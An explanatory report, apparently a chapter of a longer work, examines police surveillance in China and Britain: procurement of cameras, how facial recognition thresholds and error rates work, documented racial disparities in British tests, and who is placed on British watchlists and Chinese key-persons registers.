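The number of procurement notices ChinaFile examined grew by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, about a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment. In a narrower set of 22,061 notices announcing contract winners, only one notice from 2009 contained the phrase "human face", compared with about 470 from 2019. More than 8,500 agencies appeared as buyers. Most were local police bureaus, and about 10 per cent were Party organisations. Contracts from 2016 to 2020 that mentioned Sharp Eyes were worth more than 14 billion renminbi ($2.1 billion).

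The figures are probably too low overall, because they include only what agencies published and left online. Only 176 of the 76,375 notices came from Xinjiang, although the authorities there were building an especially extensive system, and ChinaFile suspects that officials deleted others after press coverage. The growth rate is less certain, because one purchase can produce several notices and some of the increase may reflect agencies posting more of their tenders online. The contract awards are better evidence that agencies bought equipment, but they do not prove that anyone installed it or that it worked.

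Researchers have continued to use the method. In 2022 The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* drew on bidding documents that ChinaFile had collected. In 2026 Mishel Kondi of C4ADS, an American research organisation, used more than 300,000 procurement records to study Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong (Tatlow and Feng, 2026, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*).

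### Where Xiqiao put its cameras

Xiqiao is a town of roughly 300,000 people in the city of Foshan, in Guangdong. In July 2019, its Party office for "stability maintenance" sought 300 facial recognition cameras. The town had already commissioned more than 1,100 other cameras since 2006. ChinaFile's *Xiqiao Township's Hierarchy of Human Needs* translates the reasoning behind the plan.

The planners began with clothing, food, housing and transport, which everyone needs. They added culture, entertainment, healthcare, finance and travel, then listed the places where people go for each. The network therefore needed cameras at places such as restaurants, markets, clinics and hospitals.

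The planners also considered how easily a camera could capture a face. They put security checks at stations first, because people pass through them one at a time and the authorities could learn who was entering or leaving the town. They put the entrances of places such as shopping centres, hotels and schools second. Pavements, crossings and the entrances to scenic areas were hardest, because people move through them in all directions.

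A tourist who took the bus to Mount Xiqiao could pass one of three cameras at the bus station and another at the stop near the foot of the mountain. There would be more at a public toilet, a waterfall and a hotel. ChinaFile counted at least nine chances for the police to capture her face on the way up, and a tenth at the summit, from a camera beside the statue of the goddess Guanyin.

Some of this reasoning may have come from a contractor. The companies that manage Chinese tenders often write the supporting documents, and the plan also provides for cameras at airports, ports and subway stations, which suggests it was based on a template for a large city. But the town's officials evidently shared the aim, as another document outlining their purchases promised a "breakthrough in addressing the difficult problem of how to control people". Officials in neighbouring Shunde had a similar plan in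 2018 and said national and provincial guidance had helped determine where the cameras went.

### Gaps between systems

ChinaFile found no single database that held all of China's surveillance data. Local governments hired their own contractors, so even a sophisticated system could lose a person who crossed a county line. The police had separate databases for residents, fugitives and migrants. They also had the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data on residents of Xinjiang and flags people for investigation. In Shishan, officials were still trying to let users access several databases with one log-in.

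Facial recognition was also less common than the camera totals suggest. Chongxin, a county in Gansu, sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019 but listed only five as compatible with facial recognition. Three were for the bus station and two for a temple that attracts tourists.

It is harder to establish how well the systems worked. Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project in New York, told ChinaFile that companies competing for contracts probably exaggerate what their products can do. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch said her organisation had documented purchases for "police clouds", which would combine data across a province, but knew much less about whether the police had combined it. In February 2020 police detained the lawyer Xu Zhiyong, who had spent nearly two months in hiding without using a mobile phone. Outsiders could not tell whether facial recognition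 had helped police find him.

Samantha Hoffman, then at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warned against taking these gaps as proof of chaos. She pointed to growing standardisation and said the projects would take years or decades. A 2026 tender from the Changning branch of the Shanghai Public Security Bureau supports her view but also shows large remaining gaps. The branch's platform follows GB/T 28181 and can manage a million camera feeds, although it can transmit only 3,000 at once. When the tender appeared, the platform could take in video only from cameras the police had installed, not from privately owned ones, and had limited ability to share video with other government departments. The branch, in one of China's richest cities, was seeking equipment to fix both problems, including a link to the district's Sharp Eyes platform, six years after the national deadline.

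### AI upgrades since 2024

In 2024, after a series of violent attacks in public places, the minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, told police to upgrade their equipment and use AI to predict trouble. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, said the attacks exposed the limits of a system that was poor at judging the intentions of people not already under explicit surveillance.

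China is upgrading its surveillance network with AI, according to procurement documents and people familiar with the contracts cited in the Financial Times (Olcott, 2026, *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*). Many of the cameras date from the mid-2010s and have been exposed to years of heat and humidity. With Hikvision's latest products, an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and retrieve matching footage, while the previous system needed an image for an automatic search. Other new equipment sends an alert when a crowd builds up, someone drives erratically, or a person lingers by a bridge and may be suicidal.

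Before mid-2020, authorities in Zhejiang and Guangxi were already seeking cameras that could detect a person pacing back and forth. Searching by written description is a larger change than detecting such behaviour, because officers can look for someone without a photograph or a name. More of the analysis also takes place in the camera or on a nearby server, which speeds up alerts and reduces cloud computing bills.

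Spending has been modest so far. The 12 tenders the Financial Times reviewed had budgets of just under 1 million to about 10 million renminbi per district. If all of China's roughly 3,000 counties and districts spent 10 million, the total would be about 30 billion renminbi, a tenth of analysts' estimate of the cost of the first generation of equipment. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, allocated 900,000 renminbi for 175 cameras with video analysis, or about 5,100 each.

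Replacing every camera would be expensive because a new AI camera can cost up to three times as much as older equipment. Some local governments have already delayed or missed payments on existing contracts. Some authorities therefore keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the video, so the upgrade isn't visible from the street.

In August 2026, Ji Jing's article *AI-empowered safety* in the state magazine Beijing Review described AI as "deeply embedded" in Chinese public security. The tenders suggest an earlier stage of adoption. Industry insiders told Olcott that the first installations were concentrated in crowded city districts, including areas around military and government buildings.

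China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes proposals for predictive policing that would combine street video with satellite images, noise readings, social media posts and reports from social services. One patent describes software that would warn police as an incident began to develop and would improve by reviewing footage of incidents it had missed. The patent does not show that police use the software or that its predictions are accurate.

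AI may also help the central government view information across agencies that it has not managed to unify. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, call this a "workaround, not a restructuring", because Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but left the bureaucracy fragmented. Software can only search footage it has access to, so police in a district like Changning still need the connections that the 2015 guideline called for.

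## How face matching works and how often it errs

Connecting a camera to a police database helps officers find someone only if the software can tell that person's face from everyone else's, which it usually can. But when a system compares millions of passers-by with thousands of photographs, even very rare mistakes add up. Police can raise or lower the number of mistakes by changing one setting.

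### From a face to a stop

Suppose the woman whose purse the thief stole walks past a live facial recognition van a week later. She is not on the watchlist, so any alert about her will be false.

The software looks for faces in the video and skips those that are too small or turned too far from the camera. A neural network then converts each remaining face into a list of numbers called a template. Its developers have trained it on many photographs so that two pictures of the same person produce similar templates. A common way to compare templates *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. Suppliers use their own scales, so a score of 0.6 from one product does not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

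The system compares a template of a passer-by's face with every image on the watchlist, about 18,000 comparisons in London. If any similarity score passes the threshold, nearby officers see the passer-by's picture beside the watchlist photograph and decide whether to stop them.

No threshold score separates every pair of pictures of the same person from every pair of pictures of different people. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, of NeoFace, the software that the Met and South Wales Police use. In searches with still photographs, the highest score between two different people was 0.653, excluding a pair of identical twins. Thirteen of about 4,000 comparisons between pictures of the same person scored lower than that, typically because of glasses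 or shadows over the eyes. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is normal for two pictures of one person. Another volunteer scored above 0.6 against five strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why.

### Two error rates and a worked example

The true-positive identification rate, or detection rate, is the share of passers-by on the watchlist who trigger a correct alert. The false-positive identification rate is the share of passers-by not on the watchlist who trigger an alert.

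False alerts become more common as the watchlist grows, because each extra photograph is another chance to mistake a passer-by for someone on the list. If each comparison has probability *p* of producing a false match and the list has *N* images, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *p* when that chance is small. Doubling the list therefore roughly doubles the false alerts. The detection rate hardly changes, because a listed person still has to match only their own photograph.

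Mansfield's volunteers walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. At its default threshold of 0.6, NeoFace falsely matched them 12 times against a list of 178,000 images, a rate of 0.3 per cent. If the rate is scaled in proportion to the length of the list, a list of 10,000 images gives 0.017 per cent, or one false alert per 6,000 people, and a list of 1,000 gives one per 60,000. This works out to about one false match in every 60 million comparisons between a face and an image on the list.

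If 10,000 people pass a camera and five of them are on a list of 10,000 images, a system with a 90 per cent detection rate (Mansfield measured 89) would produce an average of 4.5 correct alerts. At one false alert per 6,000 unlisted people, it would also produce about 1.7 false ones (9,995 ÷ 6,000). Over a quarter of the alerts would be false, even though the system correctly ignores 99.98 per cent of unlisted people. The table repeats the calculation for 10 million passes a day.

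| Assumptions | Passes by listed people | Correct alerts | False alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, one false alert per 6,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,666 | 27% |
| Same system, listed people 100 times rarer | 50 | 45 | 1,667 | 97% |
| Met threshold of 0.64: 79% detection, one false alert per 310,000 | 5,000 | 3,950 | 32 | 0.8% |

A low error rate can thus go with alerts that are nearly all wrong, if few people on the watchlist pass the camera. The British Transport Police's trial at London stations seems to be an example. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the trial had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) puts the total at over 500,000 by September, still with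 one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That is an excellent error rate, but either hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past or the cameras missed them.

The false-alert rate in the table's last row comes from the Met's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). It lists about 248 deployments between 6 January and 7 September, with watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 images. The entries total about 4.07 million faces and 2,435 alerts, of which the force confirmed 13 as false. There were about six correct alerts per 10,000 faces, so the assumption of five listed people in 10,000 is realistic for the places where the Met sends its vans.

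The log also has about 40 alerts that the force counts as true but unconfirmed. Big Brother Watch has seen people trigger alerts without officers stopping them, and says police sometimes recorded those matches as true without further checks. If all the unconfirmed alerts were false, the false share of alerts would rise from 0.5 per cent to about 2 per cent, still far below the rates of a few years ago.

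Police cannot work out the detection rate from a log of this kind, because they do not know which listed people passed unnoticed. The 79 per cent figure comes from Mansfield's test.

### London's early trials

The Met's first trials went much worse. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the ten trials for a 2019 study. They had "absolute confidence" that the match was correct in only eight of 42 cases, ABC News reported. Officers checking the alerts rejected 16 and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, 14 of whom had been wrongly matched. Officers therefore caught about half of the known errors before stopping anyone.

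Police and critics gave very different error rates for this period. Mansfield cites an evaluation of the older software in which about 0.1 per cent of passers-by, or one in 1,000, set off false alerts. Big Brother Watch counted 150 false matches among the Met's first 175, or 86 per cent. The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The first is a share of everyone scanned, which indicates how likely an innocent passer-by is to set off an alert. The second is a share of all alerts, which indicates how much an officer should trust one. As a share of all alerts, the Met's false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to deployment records that South East Londoner examined.

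The early trials also had design problems. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, in *From "Wild West" to "Responsible" AI Testing "In-the-Wild"* (2025), compared police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. They argued that such real-world testing was largely ungoverned, and that a trial ought to produce reliable evidence and protect the rights of the people scanned. The London trials were also police operations, because officers searched for real suspects among ordinary shoppers, whereas police in Berlin searched for volunteers.

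British police now defend the technology mainly by citing NPL's later work. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* refers to that work as evidence that, at some settings, the live system shows no statistically significant difference between demographic groups.

### The 2023 test of the live system

Mansfield's test avoided some of the faults of the early trials. NPL recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for film extras, and police cadets made up the youngest group. In July and August 2022 the volunteers walked through the crowd at five police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff, and staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass. The volunteers were not on the operational watchlists, and NPL later replayed the video against their photographs and the 178,000 custody images, split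 equally between Asian, black and white men and women. NPL therefore knew when the software should have recognised someone, and the list was long enough to produce some errors.

Crowds reduced detection considerably. On the busiest day the system recognised volunteers shorter than 170 centimetres on 77 per cent of their walks and taller ones on 91 per cent, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. A wanted person may be recognised even less often, since NPL had asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. The weather was sunny on all five days.

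The estimate of one false alert per 6,000 people is also uncertain because it is based on just 12 false matches, all from seven people.

### Thresholds and race in live use

NPL ran the recordings at thresholds from 0.56 to 0.64. At 0.56 the system detected 94 per cent of listed volunteers but falsely matched 33 people, of whom 22 were black, eight Asian and three white. White volunteers made 45 per cent of the walks and black volunteers 29 per cent. At 0.6, with slightly adjusted settings for finding faces, the system falsely matched three black people, four Asian people and no white people. At 0.64 it made no false matches, and its detection rate fell to 79 per cent.

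Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above, and the Met uses 0.64. At that setting the system wrongly flags far fewer black people, but it also misses more of the people police are looking for. Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the test had confirmed a bias, which police could merely mitigate by adjusting their settings. The test wrongly flagged nobody at 0.64, so it does not establish that the remaining false matches fall equally on everyone. The Met scans as many faces in little more than an hour as NPL did in its 4,000 walks.

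The Met scanned more than three million faces at these settings between September 2024 and September 2025 and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them about black people, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them. Shaun Thompson, whom the system had misidentified in February 2024, had a worse experience and took the Met to court.

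The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but the second claim is hard to accept. If 30 per cent of passers-by had been black and everyone had run the same risk, at least eight of the ten would be black only about once in 600 tries. Even if half of passers-by had been black, this would happen only about once in 18 tries. Black people made up 13.5 per cent of London's population in the 2021 census, although the share is higher in many of the places where the Met deploys the technology. The Met may have compared the figure with something other than the passing crowd.

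Even if the imbalance is real, the algorithm may not be the only cause. Most false matches are between people who look alike, so a watchlist with many black faces gives black passers-by more chances of being falsely matched. The number of people affected is very small compared with three million scans. The 2026 log does not record ethnicity, so it can't be used to check whether the pattern has continued.

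Other forces have too little data to show how often their systems err. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts from 180,000 faces. At the Met's error rate, a sample that size would produce less than one false alert on average.

### Larger disparities in retrospective searches

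Retrospective searches have a different weakness. If the person is not in the database, software without a threshold will still return the most similar strangers. NeoFace put the right person first every time when Mansfield searched for volunteers whose photographs were in the database, but this result did not cover searches for people who were missing from it. Police took the result to mean that retrospective searching had "no demographic performance variation".

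The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) did cover them. It tested the Cognitec software used for the Police National Database, with volunteers from the same study and about 180,000 images. The test included 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results were as follows.

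| Threshold | Correct match found | False match: white | False match: Asian | False match: black | False match: black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the racial disparity in false matches when it is measured as a ratio, but increases it when it is measured in percentage points. The false-match rate for black people is more than 130 times the rate for white people at 0.80 and only about four times at 0.70, but the gap between the rates grows from five percentage points to 39. For someone who might end up in a police inquiry by mistake, the gap matters more than the ratio. At 0.90 the false matches disappear but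 detection becomes unequal, with the software finding 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of black people.

A false match here puts someone in the database at risk of becoming a suspect, even if they were nowhere near a camera. Who is at risk depends partly on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, black women made up 37 per cent of the top false candidates. When NPL weighted the searches to match arrest figures, in which men predominate, black women's share fell to 9 per cent.

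The test probably understates how often real searches return a false match at a given threshold. Real searches run against more than 19 million custody photographs (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*), over 100 times as many images as NPL used. If false matches grow in proportion to the number of images, the overall rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2 per cent of searches to roughly 20 per cent. The exact figure would depend on the mix of people in the database and image quality.

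Police knew about the bias for over a year before the public did, according to the civil liberties group Liberty (2025). The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent, according to Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a summary of the investigation by Wilding and Boffey. Many of the candidates it removed must have been wrong, so the drop doesn't show how many correct leads police lost. But CCTV stills are usually worse than NPL's photographs, and a correct match from a poor picture can easily score below a strict threshold.

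The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in late November 2025, which it called "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office replied that training and operating practices protected the public, but asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It also bought a new algorithm, which it said had "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

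### How much the human check helps

In both live and retrospective use, the official safeguard is that a person makes the decision. Face-recognition scientists warned in evidence to the UK Parliament that the accuracy of the final identification therefore depends on the operator who chooses among the software's candidates.

People are not very good at matching strangers' faces. In a 2014 experiment by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers accepted a photograph of the wrong person 14 per cent of the time. The task is harder when software has already picked out the most similar faces from thousands or millions. Operators may also defer to the software, a risk that Oswald, McCartney and colleagues raised in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*.

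Officers can quickly correct a mistaken live alert by asking the person they stop for identification. An investigator with a still from last month's CCTV needs other evidence, such as a phone record or a witness, to discover that a suggested match is wrong.

### What outsiders know about Chinese systems

Chinese companies have published impressive results, but mostly from tests under conditions very different from those on a street. In 2014 researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, some of whom founded the company SenseTime, reported 99.15 per cent accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. This was an advance, but an error rate near 1 per cent per comparison would produce roughly 100 false matches for every passer-by checked against a list of 10,000 faces.

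Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are much better evidence, because NIST runs the companies' algorithms on photographs they have not seen. The Shanghai company Yitu ranked at or near the top in 2018. NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects found that many algorithms produced more false matches for East Asian faces than for white ones, but that several developed in China did not. A likely reason is the photographs the developers used for training. NIST's tests used mainly mugshots and application photographs, so they show that the best Chinese software is good, but not how well it performs on an ageing camera above a crossing.

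The best-known field demonstration took place in December 2017, when police in Guiyang, in south-west China, let the BBC reporter John Sudworth try to evade their camera network. They added his photograph to a watchlist, and officers stopped him seven minutes after he set off on foot through the city. The police could evidently send officers in response to a camera alert. But they had chosen the place and knew he was coming, and one successful search does not show how many other people the system would have flagged at the same threshold.

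Mistakes occasionally become public. In 2018 a system in Ningbo that displayed jaywalkers' faces on a public screen wrongly flagged Dong Mingzhu, the head of an air-conditioner company. The camera had picked up her face from an advertisement on a passing bus.

Searching the whole population is much harder than checking a watchlist. The South China Morning Post reported in 2017 that China was building a system to match any face against the identity photographs of 1.3 billion people, with a target of about 90 per cent accuracy. Even at the error rate that Mansfield measured for NeoFace, one false match in 60 million comparisons, each search would wrongly match about 20 people. Police would have to narrow the list by location, age or phone records, or choose the face that looked closest.

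Chinese police do not seem to publish anything like the Met's log of alerts. In Xiaoshan, each watchlist has its own alarm threshold, so officers could set one list to flag almost any resemblance and another to flag only near-certain matches. Outsiders cannot check which settings officers use, how many false alerts result, or whether some ethnic groups are falsely flagged more often.

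## Who the police look for

Police have to choose whom to look for, because control room staff cannot watch all the footage they receive and face matching software can find only people whose faces have been entered into it. An operator may follow someone on screen because they look suspicious. Police may also put named people on a list and use software to find them, or search for anyone with a particular characteristic, such as driving through a certain district or belonging to a certain ethnic group. The method affects whether people can find out that they were chosen, and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

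### Operators' judgement

Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong spent almost 600 hours in three British control rooms in the mid-1990s and found that operators mostly followed young men. According to their book *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999), 93 per cent of the people singled out were male. About 40 per cent were teenagers, who made up some 15 per cent of the population. Operators singled out Black people 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as their share of the population would suggest. They seldom followed women, and about one case in ten looked like voyeurism.

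Norris and Armstrong also noted the apparent reason each time operators followed someone. They recorded suspected crime in 30 per cent of cases and disorder in 22 per cent, but saw no obvious reason in 36 per cent. The share with no obvious reason was 65 per cent for teenagers and 21 per cent for people over 30. The population comparison is imperfect, because teenagers and young men may spend more time in town centres than other residents. But that would not explain why operators needed less reason to follow teenagers than people over 30.

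Two researchers found this pattern by sitting in the room with the operators and counting whom they followed. The people on the street had no way of discovering it. The operators' managers could hardly have corrected it, because operators did not have to justify following someone if nothing came of it.

Officers still use this kind of judgement alongside facial recognition. Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026) describes an operation in Manchester in November 2026, which the migrants' rights charity attended to monitor it and intervene in stops. Its observers saw officers stop a young Black man walking with his hood up and his face down. The officers called this suspicious, although it was a cold day.

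### Who may be on a British watchlist

The Met has published detailed rules on whom it may look for with live facial recognition (LFR). The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) sets out the current version, dated September 2024, at length. An officer who wants to use LFR must apply in writing, and an authorising officer must decide whether the operation fits one of the permitted uses and is proportionate. The watchlist depends on which use applies.

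| Use | People who may be on the list |
|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | People the local police suspect of offences common in that area; anyone suspected of serious crime; anyone wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders; serious offenders under supervision |
| Missing-person hotspot | All missing people the Met is seeking |
| Protecting an event or critical infrastructure | Suspects in serious crimes or threats to public safety; anyone wanted by the courts; people convicted or cautioned under terrorism laws; people under certain court orders; serious offenders under supervision; people sought for questioning under border-security powers |
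| Specific intelligence that someone is likely to be there | Suspects in serious crimes; anyone wanted by the courts; serious offenders under supervision; missing or vulnerable people; victims of serious crime |

The thief who took the woman's purse could be on a hotspot list, because the permitted offence types include theft, fraud, criminal damage, drug offences and immigration offences.

The rules tie each list to a place and a purpose, but the Met's lists typically contain more than 15,000 images. One reason is that a hotspot list is only partly local. Someone wanted by a court over an offence in Croydon can also be on a list for Camden. Lists used to be much shorter in south Wales, where the High Court recorded in 2019 that they had contained 400 to 800 people.

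The Met must delete a watchlist as soon as it reasonably can, and within 24 hours. This stops an old list from circulating, but the photographs and police records used to compile it remain, so the same person can be on the next list.

Police do not normally tell people that they are on a watchlist, but the public can read the categories of people who may be included, and courts can rule on those categories. In 2020 the Court of Appeal objected to a category used by South Wales Police, "other persons where intelligence is required", because it gave officers too much choice over whom to include.

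Under the Met's rules, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention, although officers are generally expected to speak to the person. But the software can match the wrong person. In February 2024, near London Bridge, it matched Shaun Thompson with his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm. Officers doubted that they had the right man, but they questioned him anyway and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. A passport photograph on his phone helped to confirm his identity. The Met later paid him a settlement.

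Thompson could prove that he was someone else, but a mistake is harder to correct when the software has identified the right person from an out-of-date record. In Manchester, Right to Remain saw officers rely on what appeared to be old or incorrect information about people's bail conditions, including where they were allowed to go.

### Children and registered sex offenders

In December 2025, Liberty Investigates' *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12* revealed that children had been on live facial recognition watchlists. According to Liberty's *Facial recognition consultation* (2026), there were hundreds of them, and the police could not say exactly how many or why each was there. Police may be looking for a 12-year-old who has run away from a care home, or for one they suspect of robbery. If a force does not record the reason, neither the child's family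 nor a regulator can judge whether the child should have been on the list.

Police also use LFR to check on registered sex offenders, who must by law keep the police informed of details such as their address. According to the Home Office, officers at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026 stopped 86 of them and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration requirements. The other 79 were presumably allowed to leave.

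The case that best supports such checks is David Cheneler's. In January 2025, an LFR camera in south London picked out the 73-year-old, who was alone with a six-year-old girl. He had served nine years in prison for 21 offences against children. Police had put him on the list because a court order restricted his contact with children, not because they wanted him for a new crime. He went to prison for two years, Liberty Investigates reported.

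A list limited to wanted suspects would have missed him. But when police use cameras to check whether people are obeying restrictions, most of those they stop may have done nothing wrong. Right to Remain reported that officers in Manchester stopped people on bail or on licence from prison who were not breaching their conditions. A person under a court order at least knows about the order and can ask a court to change it.

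### Immigration enforcement

The Home Office has expanded the group of people it can put on its immigration watchlist. When live facial recognition trials began in November 2025 at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, the list could contain only people subject to deportation orders, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports*. By February 2026, the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* (IE stands for Immigration Enforcement) also allowed the list to include people wanted on warrant for immigration-related crimes, though the operations were still at ports.

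A new version, published on 8 October 2026, extended LFR to administrative enforcement, which deals with breaches of immigration rules without a criminal prosecution. The new targets could include people who have overstayed their visas, according to Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that the Home Office requires a specific justification for each use and forbids officers to act on an automated alert alone. It also reports that Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the move from criminal to administrative breaches a difference in kind.

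This is a clear example of function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than its original ones. It also makes the accuracy of Home Office records more important. The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, pointed to earlier errors in electronic visa records. If the database wrongly shows that someone has no right to be in the country, even a correct facial match will lead officers to a person who has broken no rule, and raising the similarity threshold cannot prevent that. Computer Weekly asked the Home Office how it finds and corrects such errors, but got no reply.

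The Manchester operation, on 25 and 26 November, was the first that immigration officers and police had run jointly with LFR. They parked two vans in Piccadilly Gardens, a busy square where many food delivery riders work, near the main station. Right to Remain's observers saw several police arrests on the first day but no immigration arrests. The Home Office's signs referred to people "attempting to enter the UK" in breach of a deportation order, which made sense at the port of Holyhead but not in central Manchester. The signs also stood right beside the vans. The observers estimated that the cameras could scan faces at least 50 metres away, so they would have scanned many people before those people could read the signs.

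### China's key persons

Chinese police have kept registers of people to watch since the 1950s. Their modern term is "key persons", and police documents commonly list seven categories:

- people linked to terrorism
- people who threaten "stability"
- people linked to drugs
- fugitives
- people with serious criminal records
- people with mental illness whom the police consider dangerous
- petitioners who have come to official attention

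Petitioners are people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities, which Chinese law allows. An older register, the "key population", also covers people released from prison within the past five years. Local police add their own categories. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform flags people for a much wider range of reasons.

A neighbourhood police officer typically proposes a name, and a more senior officer or the county police bureau approves it without needing a court's agreement. Other bodies also supply information, including petition offices and the health services that register people with severe mental illness. Estimates of the total differ widely. Emile Dirks and Sarah Cook put it in the tens of millions in *China's Surveillance State Has Tens of Millions of New Targets* (2019), while Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State* (2024) gives a lower figure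 based on local police records.

The response to an alert depends on the person's category. Police arrest fugitives. They may make a registered drug user take a urine test, sometimes years after the person stopped using drugs. If a petitioner sets off for Beijing, officials from their home district may try to intercept them and bring them back. In other cases, officers just record the movement or phone the person to ask where they are going.

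The New York Times described one petitioner's precautions in *'An Invisible Cage'* (2022). Zhang Yuqiao, then 74, first petitioned for compensation over the torture of his family during the Cultural Revolution, and later over what he described as police targeting of them. When he travelled to Beijing, he turned off his phone, paid in cash and bought train tickets to false destinations.

The authorities install cameras specifically to watch some key persons. Chinascope reports that a Shanghai man whom they had labelled a "key monitored individual" told Radio Free Asia that three or four cameras pointed at his home. The cameras belonged to the city police, the district police and the neighbourhood management. He no longer had to tell anyone when he was going out, because the cameras tracked him from his door.

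He evidently knew about his label, but many people have to infer theirs from a police visit or a blocked journey. There is no public procedure for challenging a label, and the police who assign it also decide when to remove it. China's key persons, like the people on British watchlists, include fugitives and serious offenders, and neither country limits its lists to people suspected of a new crime. But Britain's published categories have no equivalent of China's petitioners, whom the police watch because they have complained about the government.

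### Project Champion

British police have also chosen targets by category. In early 2010, contractors put up cameras around Washwood Heath and Sparkbrook, two districts of Birmingham with large Muslim populations. The police scheme, Project Champion, involved 218 cameras, 72 of them hidden. Many could read number plates, and the police planned to record vehicles entering and leaving, including those of residents who were not suspects.

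Officials told residents and councillors that the cameras would deal with vehicle crime, drugs and antisocial behaviour, but the £3 million budget came from a counter-terrorism fund. The Guardian reported the source of the money in June 2010, after residents started asking questions. The police put plastic bags over the visible cameras and promised not to switch them on.

Sara Thornton, the chief constable of Thames Valley Police, then reviewed the project. She found little evidence that its planners had thought about whether it complied with the law, and criticised them for concealing its purpose. West Midlands Police apologised and in 2011 removed the cameras, which had never gone into operation.

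None of the normal approvals had stopped the project, but the residents discovered the selection and reversed it within about a year. They had some luck, since the visible cameras were hard to miss and somebody could trace the funding. They also had councillors they could press and a newspaper willing to investigate, and the police could not easily ignore the councillors or the newspaper.

### Software that looks for Uyghurs

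Some Chinese police forces have gone further and tried to identify people's ethnicity from their faces. In *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans* (2019), The New York Times reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city in the central province of Henan, had used software 500,000 times in a month to check whether passers-by were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in the north-west. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought similar software since 2018. One supplier, CloudWalk, advertised a system that would alert police if the number of Uyghurs in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days.

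In December 2020, the surveillance research company IPVM published a 2018 Huawei document about a test of Megvii's facial recognition software. One of the functions that passed was a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in the real world, but the document shows that engineers treated ethnic detection as an ordinary feature to check. Sanmenxia is better evidence of use, because police there ran the software on the public.

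Neither case shows how accurate the software was, but greater accuracy would not remove the main objection. In an ordinary search, a false match leads the police to the wrong person, but a search for Uyghurs in general singles out people who have done nothing wrong even when the matches are correct.

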